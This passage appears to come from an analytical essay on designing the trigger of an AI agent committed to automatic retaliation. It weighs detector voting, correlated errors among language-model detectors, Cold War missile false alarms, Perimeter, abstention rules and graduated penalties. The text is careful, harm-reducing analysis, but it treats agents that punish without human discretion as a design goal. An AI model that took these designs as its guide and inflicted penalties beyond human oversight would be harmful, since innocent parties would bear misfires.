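| 4 | 52.2% | 0.0006% | 0.52 |

Requiring two votes scores best on J. With a penalty of 100, requiring three instead would lower the margin from 97 to 89 and cut misfires from 14 to about 0.5 per 1,000 quiet periods. Few designers would refuse that trade unless they had reason to fear a rival with a gain between 89 and 97.

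J gives equal weight to the two error rates, although they apply to very different numbers of cases. Smits (2010), in *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio*, worked out what this implies for medical tests. If a quarter of the people tested have a disease, using J treats one missed case as equal to three false alarms. By the same formula, if one period in 1,000 contains an attack, one unpunished attack counts as much as 999 misfires.

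Smits still considered J suitable for screening for a rare disease, where a positive result only sends someone to a doctor. When a positive result leads to an invasive procedure, doctors want a test that rarely gives healthy people a positive result. Retaliation is rare, like the disease in the first case, and a positive result has serious consequences, as in the second.

*Estimating the optimal threshold for a diagnostic biomarker* describes a version of the index, used in medical statistics, that allows for this. It multiplies the false-positive rate by the harm of a false positive relative to the benefit of a correct detection, and by the ratio of healthy to diseased people. For a trigger, this means maximising D − wF, where D is the detection rate, F is the false-positive rate and w is the combined weight. In Aambø's easiest environment, requiring three votes scores better than requiring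 two once w exceeds about 7. If a misfire does as much harm as a justified retaliation does good, w passes that level when attacks come less often than once in eight periods. At one attack in 1,000 periods, requiring all four votes scores highest.

The medical analogy fails here because demanding more proof may make attacks more common, which it doesn't do for diseases. Requiring all four votes leaves a margin of 52, which still deters the rival that would gain 20 from attacking but not one that would gain 80. It would be safer for the designer to decide on the largest gain the threat has to deter, and then adopt the strictest rule whose margin exceeds it. For a gain of 80, that rule requires three votes.

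### When detectors make the same mistakes

All the figures so far assume independent errors. Aambø made the same assumption but acknowledged that it is highly unlikely to hold in a real coalition, whose members share intelligence and influence one another. Detectors do not communicate, but they may still fail together if they share training data, a definition of an attack or a faulty cable.

Let ρ be the correlation between two detectors' false alarms, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always occur together. The probability that both raise a false alarm in the same quiet period is

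f² + ρ × f × (1 − f)

With ρ = 0.3, this is 0.0004 + 0.3 × 0.0196 = 0.63%, so requiring both detectors to agree produces about 6.3 misfires over 1,000 quiet periods, compared with 0.4 if the detectors were independent. When one detector raises a false alarm, the other also raises one 31% of the time, rather than 2%. If attacks come once in 1,000 periods, only 12% of triggers are responses to real attacks.

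The deterrence margin does not reveal this. If the detectors' misses have the same correlation, both detect the same attack more often, and the margin rises slightly, from 81 to 83. The threat would deter a rival as well as before, but innocent parties would suffer 16 times as many misfires as the designer had planned for.

Even tiny correlations matter when false alarms are rare, because f² is small. In the illustration, a correlation of 0.02 doubles the misfires. With two out of three detectors, a correlation of 0.3 between each pair gives between 6 and 19 misfires instead of 1.2, depending on how often all three misfire together. The margin is then between about 87 and 96, so it may no longer be better than a single detector's.

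The classic test of whether separately written programs fail independently is Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Engineers had hoped that running several such programs and taking a vote would mask the faults in any one of them. Knight and Leveson had students at two universities separately write 27 programs from one specification, each to decide from simulated radar echoes whether an object was a threat and whether to launch an interceptor.

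Twenty-three of the programs each gave correct results in more than 99.9% of a million tests. But two or more programs failed on the same test 1,255 times, when independent failures at the same rates would have produced about 126. On two tests, eight programs failed together. About half of the faults appeared in more than one program, often in programs from both universities. For example, some students forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. The experiment counted a failure if any of 241 outputs was wrong, and only one of those was the launch decision, so these are not rates of false launches. Knight and Leveson said that voting might still help, but less than the theory predicted.

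Supporters of the voting method criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Forty years after the experiment, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated it with AI coding agents in place of students, in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They varied the agent, the underlying model and the programming language, and 48 programs passed the entrance test. Two or more programs failed together 429 times in a million, against 115 expected. The researchers traced many of the shared failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification, which every agent had read.

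Taking the majority vote of three programs still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million, and 11,844 of the 17,296 possible trios had no failures. A designer can probably expect a similar result from detectors built separately to do the same job, with far fewer failures than a single detector but far more than the binomial formula predicts.

Language models used as detectors may do worse. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied the responses of more than 350 models to multiple-choice questions and other tasks. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. On another, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company had more errors in common. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies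 and had different designs. This is a problem for a designer who relies on the best few models on the market to check each other.

In a quiet period, a yes-or-no detector can be wrong only by raising a false alarm, so what matters for a trigger is how often two detectors are wrong at once. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this for nine models from seven families. The models judged how pairs of sentences relate, and an answer counted as wrong if it differed from the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.33 to 0.39 across three sets of questions, slightly above the 0.3 in the illustration.

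Kohli converted the correlation into a number of independent votes with the formula n ÷ [1 + (n − 1)ρ], which gives 2.2 for nine judges (n) and a correlation (ρ) of 0.39. Adding judges hardly helps, because the result can never exceed 1 ÷ ρ, or about 2.6. On the main set of questions, the nine models were right 90.9% of the time when they all gave the same answer, whereas nine independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. Unanimity would be a poor reason to start a punishment if almost one in ten unanimous verdicts were wrong. Sentence judgments are an imperfect stand-in for attack detection, since people disagree about many of them, but Kohli found that item difficulty explained only a small part of the gap.

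In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one of the 15 answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time and outvoted the models that got it right.

Designers can reduce the overlap in detectors' mistakes by choosing models that differ from one another. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared 38 models by how well a compression program could use one model's text to shorten another's, a rough measure of whether similar processes produced them. The rate of shared wrong answers beyond chance was about half as high in the most diverse pairs (0.086) as in the least diverse (0.167). Comparing the meanings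 of the texts predicted almost none of this difference. Even the most diverse pairs still made the same mistakes more often than chance.

Designers can at least measure how often two detectors raise false alarms together, which is the part of the problem that hurts the innocent. Quiet periods are plentiful, so designers can test the detectors then, with no penalty attached. But they can't learn from this trial what will happen when innocent behaviour changes. For example, the spread of coding agents set off Sophos' rules for catching intruders, and it would probably have set off several detectors at once if they had been built on the same older data.

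### Voting on a shared record

Voting cannot correct an error in the evidence if all the voters rely on the same evidence. An experiment with people in *Individual, Dictator, and Democratic punishment in public good games* (Ambrus and Greiner, 2019) separates this problem from another that voting does solve. Groups of five played 20 rounds in which each member could either keep 50 points or contribute them, which gave every member 15 points. Members could then punish one another. In some groups each person decided individually whom to punish, in others a randomly chosen member decided for everyone, and in others punishing someone required votes from at least three of the four other members.

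In half of the design, anyone who contributed had a 10% chance of being falsely recorded in public as a non-contributor. Under these conditions, members of groups that voted earned the most, about 58 points per round, compared with 51 under individual punishment and 46 under a single decider. Non-contributors lost about as much under voting as under individual punishment, so voting did not weaken the threat of punishment.

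The vote mostly removed spiteful punishment. Some players punished people whose record showed that they had contributed, often in revenge for being punished themselves, but such attempts almost never won a majority. Contributors with a correct record lost 2.1 points on average under individual punishment and 0.2 under voting. But all the voters saw the same record, so when it was false, they were all wrong. With those cases included, people who had actually contributed lost 3.4 points under individual punishment and 2.0 under voting, though the statistical evidence for this difference was weak.

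This benefit matters mainly where several owners, each with their own grudges, control a joint agent, because software detectors have no spite to filter out. Ambrus and Greiner also found that contributors tended to contribute less in the round after individuals punished them, but showed no clear drop after punishment by vote or by a single decider. An innocent party may react somewhat better to a misfire if it comes from a procedure rather than an enemy.

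### Different kinds of evidence

Detectors that observe different physical effects of an attack are less likely to share a mistake. During the Cold War, the US missile-warning system used satellites to detect the heat of a burning rocket motor and ground radars to then track the missile. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two US senators, called this approach "dual phenomenology" and considered it an important check on ambiguous data. Some natural events on the ground and in the atmosphere can look like a rocket motor to a heat sensor, but they don't produce a radar track of an incoming missile.

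The satellites had to be sensitive enough to miss nothing, so they raised many alarms, and an agent that retaliated on the first satellite reading would have caused a disaster. Between January 1979 and June 1980, officers held 3,703 routine conferences about readings or changes in the sensors and another 147 about detections that might have threatened North America. Only four events went to the next level, a threat assessment conference, and none to the highest, which would have included the president.

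Two of those four events began inside the computers. On 9 November 1979, a test scenario got into the live system at NORAD, the US and Canadian air defence command, and its screens showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles approaching. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* recounts that Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, was about to ring President Carter when he learned that the alarm was false. *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979), a set of White House papers that includes the defence secretary's report to Carter, states that the satellites and radars were working normally and showed no missiles. Officers noticed the contradiction within about a minute and dismissed the threat in less than six minutes, but fighter aircraft had already taken off.

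Another false alarm came on 3 June 1980. The screens at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the nuclear bombers, showed two missiles and soon afterwards 200, and crews started their engines. The direct feeds from the sensors again showed nothing. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980) traced this and two similar alarms to a single component that prepared NORAD's messages for transmission and was randomly putting 2s where there should have been zeros.

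On 6 June 1980 the same fault put false missiles on the screens of Strategic Air Command, the Pentagon's command centre and its alternate site. NORAD's own screen, which received its data by another route, showed none. A majority vote among the four command posts would have wrongly reported an attack, by three to one. The three had received copies of one faulty message, so their agreement was no further evidence of an attack. A rule requiring both heat and radar readings, taken straight from the sensors, would not have triggered an alarm that month or in November 1979.

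If all the detectors depend on one component, the misfire rate can't be lower than the rate at which that component causes false alarms. In the illustration, if a shared data line causes a false alarm in 0.5% of quiet periods, the agent will misfire in at least five of every 1,000 quiet periods, regardless of how many detectors feed into the line or how good they are. NORAD switched to a backup computer with completely different hardware and software. Strategic Air Command told its duty officer that, under most conditions, he should compare the sensors' direct reports with NORAD's before alerting the crews.

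In these incidents, people compared the readings and did more than count how many agreed. They noticed that the command posts were showing different numbers of missiles and that the pattern didn't fit a real attack. A committed agent has no duty officer to make these comparisons, but its designer can build some of these checks into the trigger. For example, an agent that guards a company's data might retaliate only if it detects both a suspicious pattern in network traffic and the opening of a decoy file that no legitimate user needs.

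Several detectors can correctly report the same event without establishing that it is an attack. One of the four threat assessment conferences followed the launch of four real Soviet missiles in a training exercise, one of which seemed to be on an unusual course. Heat sensors and radars could both have reported those missiles correctly, and an agent that took their agreement as proof of an attack would have been wrong. In the Democratic Party's 2018 database test, any number of technical detectors would likewise have agreed that someone was trying to break in.

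### What agreement costs the threat

A rule that requires all detectors to agree is as slow as its slowest detector. Early-warning radars picked up long-range missiles several minutes after satellites did, in a flight that lasted about 30 minutes. The delay matters only if the rival can use the extra time.

Breakdowns weaken deterrence further. Suppose that each of two detectors is out of service 5% of the time, independently of the other. Requiring both then catches 0.81 × 0.95² = 73% of attacks, and the margin falls from 81 to 73, too low to deter a rival with a gain of 80. Knight and Leveson mention that Swedish State Railways ran two signalling programs and turned the lights red whenever the programs disagreed. Stopping a train does little harm beyond the delay, but an agent that doesn't retaliate when its detectors disagree lets some attackers go unpunished, and rivals can work that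 out in advance.

Using different kinds of evidence also creates blind spots, because some attacks will leave only one kind of trace, and a rival may choose those attacks. Suppose one of two detectors cannot register a certain type of attack, so it fires no more often during that attack than in a quiet period. A rule that requires both detectors then has a margin of less than 2 against that attack. A rule that requires any two of three detectors has a margin of 81 when one is blind and the other two work as usual.

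Rivals also have to believe that the agent is bound to retaliate. A fixed quorum is easier to explain than a human veto and leaves the agent no discretion, but rivals have to inspect three detectors instead of one. In the illustration, requiring two of three detectors to agree, rather than relying on one, raises the margin from 88 to 97 if errors are independent. That gain disappears if the extra complexity makes rivals about a tenth less confident that the agent is bound to retaliate.

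## The case for abstaining when unsure and for demanding evidence

A designer with only one detector can still make the agent more cautious. The detector can abstain when its confidence is too low, in which case the agent does not retaliate. The designer can also require specified kinds of evidence before the agent may retaliate, however confident the detector is. Neither safeguard changes the penalty, and the agent must still impose it once the condition is met.

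### What abstention does in the illustration

Suppose the detector raises both confident and doubtful alarms. Confident alarms occur in 75% of attacks and 0.2% of quiet periods, and doubtful alarms in another 15% of attacks and 1.8% of quiet periods. An agent that acts on both has the usual 90% detection rate and 2% false-alarm rate.

| | Acts on every alarm | Abstains on doubtful alarms |
|---|---|---|
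| Attacks punished | 90% | 75% |
| Margin | 88 | 75 |
| Misfires over 1,000 quiet periods | 20 | 2 |
| Harm to an innocent rival | 2,000 | 200 |
| Share of triggers that are real, at one attack in 1,000 periods | 4% | 27% |

Abstaining prevents nine misfires out of ten but lowers the margin by 13 points. The rival with a gain of 20 does not attack either way, but a rival with a gain of 80 would now attack. A designer who fears such a rival can raise the penalty from 100 to about 118, which brings the margin back to 88. The two remaining misfires then cause about 235 in harm, still far below 2,000.

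Requiring two detectors to agree does better than abstention on both counts if their errors are independent, but it causes more misfires if their false alarms often coincide. Abstention needs only one detector, but it works only if that detector's confidence is lower when it is wrong.

### What 90% confidence should mean

A detector is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 90% of the cases it rates as 90% likely to be attacks should be attacks. Researchers usually measure this with the expected calibration error. They sort the cases into bands by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more cases. A perfectly calibrated detector scores 0.

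Calibration depends on how common attacks are. Suppose a detector is trained on data in which half of the cases are attacks, and it is perfectly calibrated on that data. A score of 90% then means the evidence is nine times as likely during an attack as in a quiet period. If attacks actually occur in one of every 1,000 periods, the probability of an attack given the same evidence is 9 ÷ (9 + 999), or less than 1%.

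An effective threat makes attacks rarer than they were in the detector's training data, which leaves the detector miscalibrated. It can be a mistake for a committed agent to correct this by recalibrating the detector as attacks decline.

### Chow's rule and its limits

Chow's rule, which dates from 1970, tells a designer when a classifier should give no verdict. Let a wrong verdict cost 1, a right verdict nothing, and an abstention c. If the classifier's best guess has probability p of being right, giving that verdict costs 1 − p on average. Abstaining is cheaper when c is less than 1 − p, so the classifier should give a verdict only if

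p > 1 − c

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) uses the example of a penalty of c = 0.2 for abstaining. With that penalty, a trigger would report an attack if the probability of one was above 80%, report no attack if it was below 20%, and abstain in between.

Punishing an innocent party and missing an attack rarely cost the same, and *What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?* (2011) notes that unequal error costs lead to different thresholds. Let p now be the probability of an attack, M the cost of a misfire, L the cost of a missed attack and A the cost of abstaining. Retaliating costs (1 − p) × M on average, and clearing the suspect costs p × L. The agent should therefore

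- retaliate if p > 1 − A/M;
- clear the suspect if p < A/L;
- abstain in between.

With M at 100, L at 20 and A at 5, the agent retaliates above 95% and clears the suspect below 25%. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) also lets the penalty for abstaining vary from case to case. A designer might raise it where a delay would let an intruder take more data, which would lower the threshold for retaliation.

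Abstaining differs from clearing the suspect only if it leads the agent to do something different, such as search for more evidence or ask a person. If the agent does nothing in either case, only the upper threshold matters, and the option to abstain only makes the trigger stricter.

The uncommitted defender in the model of Baliga and colleagues already follows Chow's rule. When it abstains, it gives up the benefit of retaliating against a guilty party. That benefit, divided by the loss from retaliating in error, takes the place of c in the rule.

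An agent committed to retaliating would undo that commitment if it applied Chow's rule to each case separately. In the illustration, when attacks come once in 1,000 periods, only 27% of even the confident alarms are real, so an agent that required a 95% probability that an alarm was real would never retaliate. Chow's rule goes wrong here because it counts only the harm from abstaining in a single case, when most of the harm comes from the attacks that a habit of abstaining invites.

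The designer can avoid this by setting the threshold on the strength of the evidence, meaning how many times more likely that evidence is during an attack than in a quiet period. The ratio is 375 for the confident alarms and about 8 for the doubtful ones, and neither figure changes as attacks become rarer. In practice, the designer would calibrate the detector to an assumed attack rate and keep that rate even when deterrence makes attacks rarer.

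### How well language models judge their own uncertainty

If the detector is a language model, its stated confidence is often too high. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on six sets of questions. On average the models stated 88% confidence in their answers and were right 79% of the time.

The models were most overconfident on hard questions, where abstaining matters most for a trigger. One test gave them only a person's sex and an age the person had already reached, then asked them to guess the age at death and estimate the probability that the guess was within a set number of years. For a margin of one year, they estimated 34.2%, while the true probability, calculated from US life tables, was 9.6%. For the easier margin of 20 years, they were underconfident, estimating 80.5% when the true probability was 92.0%.

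The five models marketed as reasoning models did much better on this test, with an average calibration error of 0.037 against 0.150 for the other six. All 11 date from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may well do better. The weaker models also rounded heavily, giving a multiple of 5% in 91.4% of their answers, so moving a threshold from 94% to 96% could switch off many alarms at once.

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) found that six open-weight models were up to 26% more confident in their own answers than in identical answers that appeared to come from a user. Presenting the model's answer as the user's reduced the overconfidence without retraining. A designer could do the same with a trigger by having the model rate each alarm as if someone else had raised it.

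Unfamiliar data make calibration harder, and a rival's next method of attack is likely to be unfamiliar. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) tested Mistral-7B on data unlike its training data and found it clearly overconfident at medium and high confidence. Temperature scaling, the standard fix, adjusts all of a model's scores by a single number, and it only partly corrected the problem. In *Confidence Before Answering* (2026), small add-on classifiers that estimate a model's confidence could improve calibration on familiar tasks, but the gains did not reliably carry over to unfamiliar code and factual questions.

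Some newer training methods do improve calibration on unfamiliar data. The one proposed in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* brought confidence close to accuracy. *CALIBER* (2026) also reports improvements, although it still calls calibration on unfamiliar questions "challenging". *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes a new method that cut the calibration error from 0.14 to 0.08 when the test languages differed from those used for calibration, but notes that such a shift voids the method's statistical guarantee. A designer would therefore have good average results to rely on, but no guarantee about the next case.

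None of these experiments involved detecting attacks, and designers will find few published scores to help them choose a detector. The survey *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that current benchmarks systematically under-measure both calibration and performance on unfamiliar data.

In the illustration, overconfidence would hurt the innocent without weakening the threat of retaliation. If half of the doubtful alarms came with undeserved high confidence, the agent would misfire 11 times over 1,000 quiet periods instead of twice. It would also punish more real attacks, which would raise the margin from 75 to 81. Rivals would then have no reason to test the agent and expose the fault.

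But a designer doesn't need perfect calibration. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) notes that Chow's rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice. It describes a way to choose thresholds from the ROC curve, using measured error rates instead of the classifier's own probabilities. One version also caps how often the classifier may abstain. A trial in quiet periods, as suggested earlier for pairs of detectors, would give the false-alarm rate at each threshold. The share of attacks missed because the detector abstained is much harder to measure, because real attacks are few.

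### Perimeter and the fixed list of conditions

An evidence requirement makes the agent less dependent on confidence scores. The designer specifies conditions that an outsider could in principle check, and the agent retaliates only if all of them hold. The most famous example is Perimeter, the Soviet nuclear system, although accounts of it conflict.

*Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) describes three conditions for a launch through Perimeter. First, the country's leaders had to send a preliminary command, without which the forces physically could not carry out a launch order. Then a reserve command post had to confirm nuclear explosions and establish that both the leadership and the General Staff's central command post were lost. Only then could the reserve post issue a launch order, which Perimeter's rockets would transmit directly to the missile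 silos.

The journalist Nicholas Thompson described a similar sequence in an interview published by KPBS (2009). Once switched on in a crisis, the system checked for evidence of a nuclear strike. If it found any, it tried to contact the defence ministry, and if anyone answered, it shut itself off. If nobody answered, it gave a junior official in a bunker the power to launch.

*Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993) drew on interviews with Russians who had designed and operated the system. Its account left much less to that official, with a small team carrying out certain mechanical procedures and everything else automatic. Podvig disagrees. It is unknown how much freedom the operators of the reserve post had, but Soviet documents indicate that the leadership never adopted a fully automatic mode. Podvig's earlier post, *Dr. Strangelove meets reality* (2006), quotes an official's 1985 complaint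 that a proposal for a "fully automated retaliatory strike system" had received too little attention, which suggests that the Soviet Union did not already have one.

The agreement between Thompson and Podvig on the conditions is also weaker evidence than it seems, because their sources overlap. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded*, Thompson's magazine article on Perimeter was based on an interview with Valery Yarynich, a former Soviet colonel. Podvig cites a book by Yarynich for the same conditions.

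If the list is right, its conditions would have prevented the kind of misfire that worried people most, retaliation for a false alarm. On 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites reported several missiles launched from the United States, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm to be false. Under a rule that required explosions on Soviet soil, the system would have withheld retaliation whatever Petrov had decided. Thompson argued that the system's purpose was to let leaders wait to see whether the radars had picked up missiles or a flock of geese, because they knew that retaliation would follow even if they died.

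Such evidence arrives only after the harm. The Soviet Union could accept this because it expected enough of its weapons to survive an attack. In one document that Podvig cites, the assumption was that about 15% of mobile launchers would remain and that these could destroy 80 targets in the United States. An AI agent that waits for proof of damage remains credible only if the attack cannot disable it first, for example because it runs on servers that the attacker can't reach.

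Conditions on a list can also share a cause, just as detectors can. In Blair's account, the system checked for nearby nuclear explosions and for a break in communications with the General Staff. A single accidental explosion near the command post could have produced both. The preliminary command was a different kind of safeguard because it kept the system inactive outside a crisis.

An agent committed to a fixed list of conditions cannot reconsider once they are all met. Podvig reports that Soviet leaders might have let a single explosion pass as an accident. A committed agent can show such tolerance only if its designer writes it into the rule, as Kahn did when he had his imaginary machine respond only to five explosions. Each condition added to the list also makes the agent miss some real attacks. If each condition holds in 95% of real attacks, independently of the rest, an agent that requires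 five conditions catches 77% of attacks, and one that requires ten catches only 60%.

### When finer evidence brings more attacks

Better evidence can weaken deterrence even if it never clears a guilty party. Baliga and colleagues show this in their Example 2, a story about the United States and North Korea in which the defender has made no commitment.

At first the United States has one kind of alarm, a cyberattack that seems to come from North Korean servers. It sounds after three quarters of real attacks and in a quarter of quiet periods. North Korea's gain from attacking is a third of the penalty. The United States gains half as much from hitting a guilty party as it loses from retaliating in error, so it will retaliate only if the alarm is at least 50% likely to be real.

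If North Korea attacks with probability p, the probability that an alarm is real is 3p ÷ (1 + 2p), which equals 1/2 when p is 1/4. If attacks were rarer, the United States would ignore every alarm and North Korea would do better to attack. If they were more common, the United States would retaliate after every alarm and North Korea would do better to stop. The two sides therefore settle at an attack probability of 1/4. The United States retaliates after 2/3 of alarms, so attacking raises the chance of retaliation by (3/4 − 1/4) × 2/3 = 1/3, which leaves North Korea indifferent between attacking and staying quiet. The chance of a misfire in a quiet period is 1/4 × 2/3 = 1/6.

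Then the United States learns to recognise a snippet of code that only North Korea uses. It finds the snippet after a quarter of attacks and never in a quiet period. Half of attacks set off the alarm without the snippet, and the remaining quarter still go undetected. The United States always retaliates when it finds the snippet, but an alarm without the snippet is now less convincing, because a real attack might well have left the snippet behind. The probability that such an alarm is real is now 2p ÷ (1 + p), which reaches one half only when p is 1/3.

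The chance of an attack in any period therefore rises from 1/4 to 1/3. The United States now retaliates after only a third of plain alarms, so the chance of a misfire in a quiet period halves, from 1/6 to 1/12. Per 1,000 periods, attacks rise from 250 to 333 and misfires fall from 125 to 56.

Baliga and colleagues say that this leaves the United States worse off if attacks are harmful enough. With the numbers in the example, that happens whenever an attack does more than half as much harm to the United States as retaliating in error. The model nearly guarantees this, because it assumes that the defender would rather not be attacked than be attacked and retaliate successfully.

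Other improvements in evidence strengthen deterrence in the model. Fewer false alarms always help if detection stays the same, because each remaining alarm is more convincing and an attack adds more to the risk of punishment. Failing to notice an attack can even be better than noticing it without being able to name the attacker, because an alarm that names nobody leads to no punishment for that attack and makes similar alarms about somebody else less convincing. The finer evidence in Example 2 did harm because it left the number of false alarms unchanged and gave the defender a new reason to hesitate.

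### What commitment changes

An agent committed to a rule in advance doesn't hesitate in this way. Baliga and colleagues note that a defender with the finer evidence can recover the old evidence by treating both kinds of alarm alike. An uncommitted defender can't use this option, because it will notice that the snippet is missing when it has to decide. A committed agent can treat the two alarms alike or differently, whichever works better.

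In Example 2, the best rule is to retaliate every time after the snippet and a third of the time after a plain alarm. These are the same rates as before, and they still make attacking no better than staying quiet. A slightly higher rate would make attacking worse than staying quiet, so the attacks stop.

| | Attack probability | Chance of a misfire in a quiet period |
|---|---|---|
| Uncommitted, one kind of alarm | 1/4 | 1/6 |
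| Uncommitted, with the snippet | 1/3 | 1/12 |
| Committed, one kind of alarm | about 0 | about 1/6 |
| Committed, with the snippet | about 0 | about 1/12 |

An uncommitted defender's alarms are believable only if real attacks keep occurring. The committed agent's alarms don't depend on this, so the finer evidence halves its misfires without bringing more attacks.

Example 3, described earlier, illustrates a similar point about weak evidence. Without commitment, the defender retaliates half the time after either a weak or a strong alarm. Under the best commitment, the defender ignores the weak alarm and retaliates three quarters of the time after the strong one.

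In a quiet period the weak alarm sounds a third of the time and the strong one a sixth of the time. The chance of retaliation when nobody attacked therefore falls from (1/3 + 1/6) × 1/2 = 1/4 to 1/6 × 3/4 = 1/8. The defender also punishes a smaller share of attacks, 3/8 instead of 5/12. Deterrence still improves, because the difference between the chance of retaliation after an attack and the chance without one rises from 1/6 to 1/4.

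The new rule halves attacks. Half of the time, the attacker's gain is a quarter of the penalty, which the rule is just enough to deter. The rest of the time, the gain equals the whole penalty, and nothing in the example can deter the attack. The probability that the attacker uses an opportunity therefore falls from 1 to 1/2. The paper gives 1/4 for the committed case, but that figure fits the example only as the overall attack rate, since an opportunity arises in only half of all periods. Without commitment, the overall rate is 1/2, so it also halves.

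The strong alarm is strong only in relative terms, since under the commitment it is real only half the time. The defender's benefit from hitting a guilty party varies. When that benefit is low, the defender would want to be 80% sure before retaliating, but the commitment still makes it retaliate after half of the strong alarms. Otherwise, the attacker with the smaller gain would start attacking again.

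Proposition 7 extends the lesson beyond the example by comparing two signals that differ only in what they reveal about one attacker. An attack by anyone else leaves the probability of both signals unchanged. The more informative signal is the one whose probability is multiplied by a larger factor when that attacker attacks. If commitment makes the defender at least as ready to retaliate after the less informative signal, it does the same after the more informative one. If commitment makes the defender no readier to retaliate after the more informative signal, it also makes it no readier after the less informative one. A committed defender therefore shifts its retaliation towards its best evidence. The proposition does not cover cases in which the defender would retaliate however little it stood to gain.

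### The price of insisting on the best evidence

Relying more on the best evidence is different from refusing to act without it. Suppose the committed agent in Example 2 retaliates only when it finds the snippet. It never misfires, but attacking raises the chance of punishment by only 1/4. That is less than the attacker's gain of 1/3, so the attacker strikes at every opportunity.

Commitment cannot fix this, but a heavier penalty can. If the penalty rises by more than a third, retaliating only when the snippet appears is enough to deter the rival, and the agent still never misfires. The argument for severity is stronger here than for an agent with a poor trigger, because the extra penalty never falls on an innocent party. However, this depends on the snippet never appearing in a quiet period, and few real traces are that reliable. A rival can also plan attacks that don't leave the required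 evidence.

More generally, a designer can work out how much a stricter rule would lower the margin by looking at the alarms it discards. An alarm that sounds in a share dₛ of attacks and fₛ of quiet periods contributes (dₛ − fₛ) × P to the margin. Discarding the weak alarm in Example 3 leaves the margin unchanged, because an attack does not make that alarm more likely. Discarding the doubtful alarms in the illustration lowers the margin by (0.15 − 0.018) × 100 ≈ 13 points, so they help deter attacks even though fewer than 1% of them are real when attacks come once in 1,000 periods.

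With a smaller margin, the rival also has to be surer that the agent is bound. A rival with a gain of 60 stays quiet at a margin of 88 if it is more than 68% confident of this, but at a margin of 75 it must be more than 80% confident. An evidence list may help the rival reach that confidence, because a designer can publish the list and let outsiders test the agent against staged cases. A confidence threshold is harder to demonstrate, because the rival would have to trust that the model's scores mean the same thing during a real attack as they did in the test, and on unfamiliar data they often don't.

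## The case for graduated and proportional responses

Requiring agreement, abstaining and demanding evidence all affect whether the agent retaliates, but a designer can also control how severely it retaliates. A mild response to a doubtful alarm does less harm if the alarm is false, and the agent can still be required to give it. The designer can also limit how long a punishment lasts or have the agent compensate the victims of its mistakes.

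### Two steps instead of one

A graduated response grows as evidence accumulates or attacks continue. Suppose the agent in the illustration imposes a penalty of 30 when the alarm sounds, and another 70 if a further check confirms the attack. The check confirms 80% of true alarms and 1% of false ones. An attacker then expects to lose 0.9 × (30 + 0.8 × 70) = 77.4, and a rival that stays quiet expects to lose 0.02 × (30 + 0.01 × 70) = 0.614 per period. The margin between these losses is about 77, and the harm to an innocent rival over 1,000 quiet periods falls from 2,000 to 614.

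| Response | Margin | Harm over 1,000 quiet periods |
|---|---|---|
| 100 at once | 88 | 2,000 |
| 51 at once, 49 on confirmation | 80 | 1,030 |
| 30 at once, 70 on confirmation | 77 | 614 |
| 100 on confirmation only | 72 | 20 |
| Just under 23 at once | 20 | 455 |

The immediate penalty accounts for 594 of the 614 in harm, and adds about 5 points of margin compared with waiting for confirmation. Waiting is better if the designer can raise the final penalty to 107, which gives a margin of 77 with a harm of only 21. It therefore makes sense to penalize on weak evidence only when the penalty for strong evidence cannot be raised further, perhaps because the agent has nothing more severe to impose.

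The immediate penalty is still useful as insurance, because an attacker may defeat the check. If no real attack were ever confirmed, the two-step agent would keep a margin of about 26, while the agent that waits would have none. An immediate response can also stop an attack in progress, for example by closing the account an intruder is using.

The agent can instead respond more strongly to repeated alarms. Suppose it imposes 25 for an isolated alarm and 100 if another alarm has sounded in the past ten periods. About 18% of false alarms come within ten periods of an earlier one, so the harm is about 775. For a rival considering a first attack, the margin is about 34, which includes the larger penalty for any false alarm in the next ten periods. After an alarm, the margin is at least 88. A rival that gains 60 from an attack would attack once, then wait for ten periods without an alarm before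 attacking again.

### Scaling the penalty to the attack

The last row of the table shows a proportional response, fitted to a rival that gains 20. It has no reserve, so a rival that gains 25 attacks. Each point of deterrence margin does about 23 in harm to the innocent, the same as under the full penalty, compared with 8 for the agent that imposes 30 and then 70.

Scaling the penalty to the rival's gain would restore the reserve. If false alarms look about as serious as real attacks, the agent can deter every rival by imposing a penalty slightly more than 1.14 times the rival's gain (1 ÷ 0.88). The penalty would be just over 28 for a gain of 25 and about 91 for a gain of 80.

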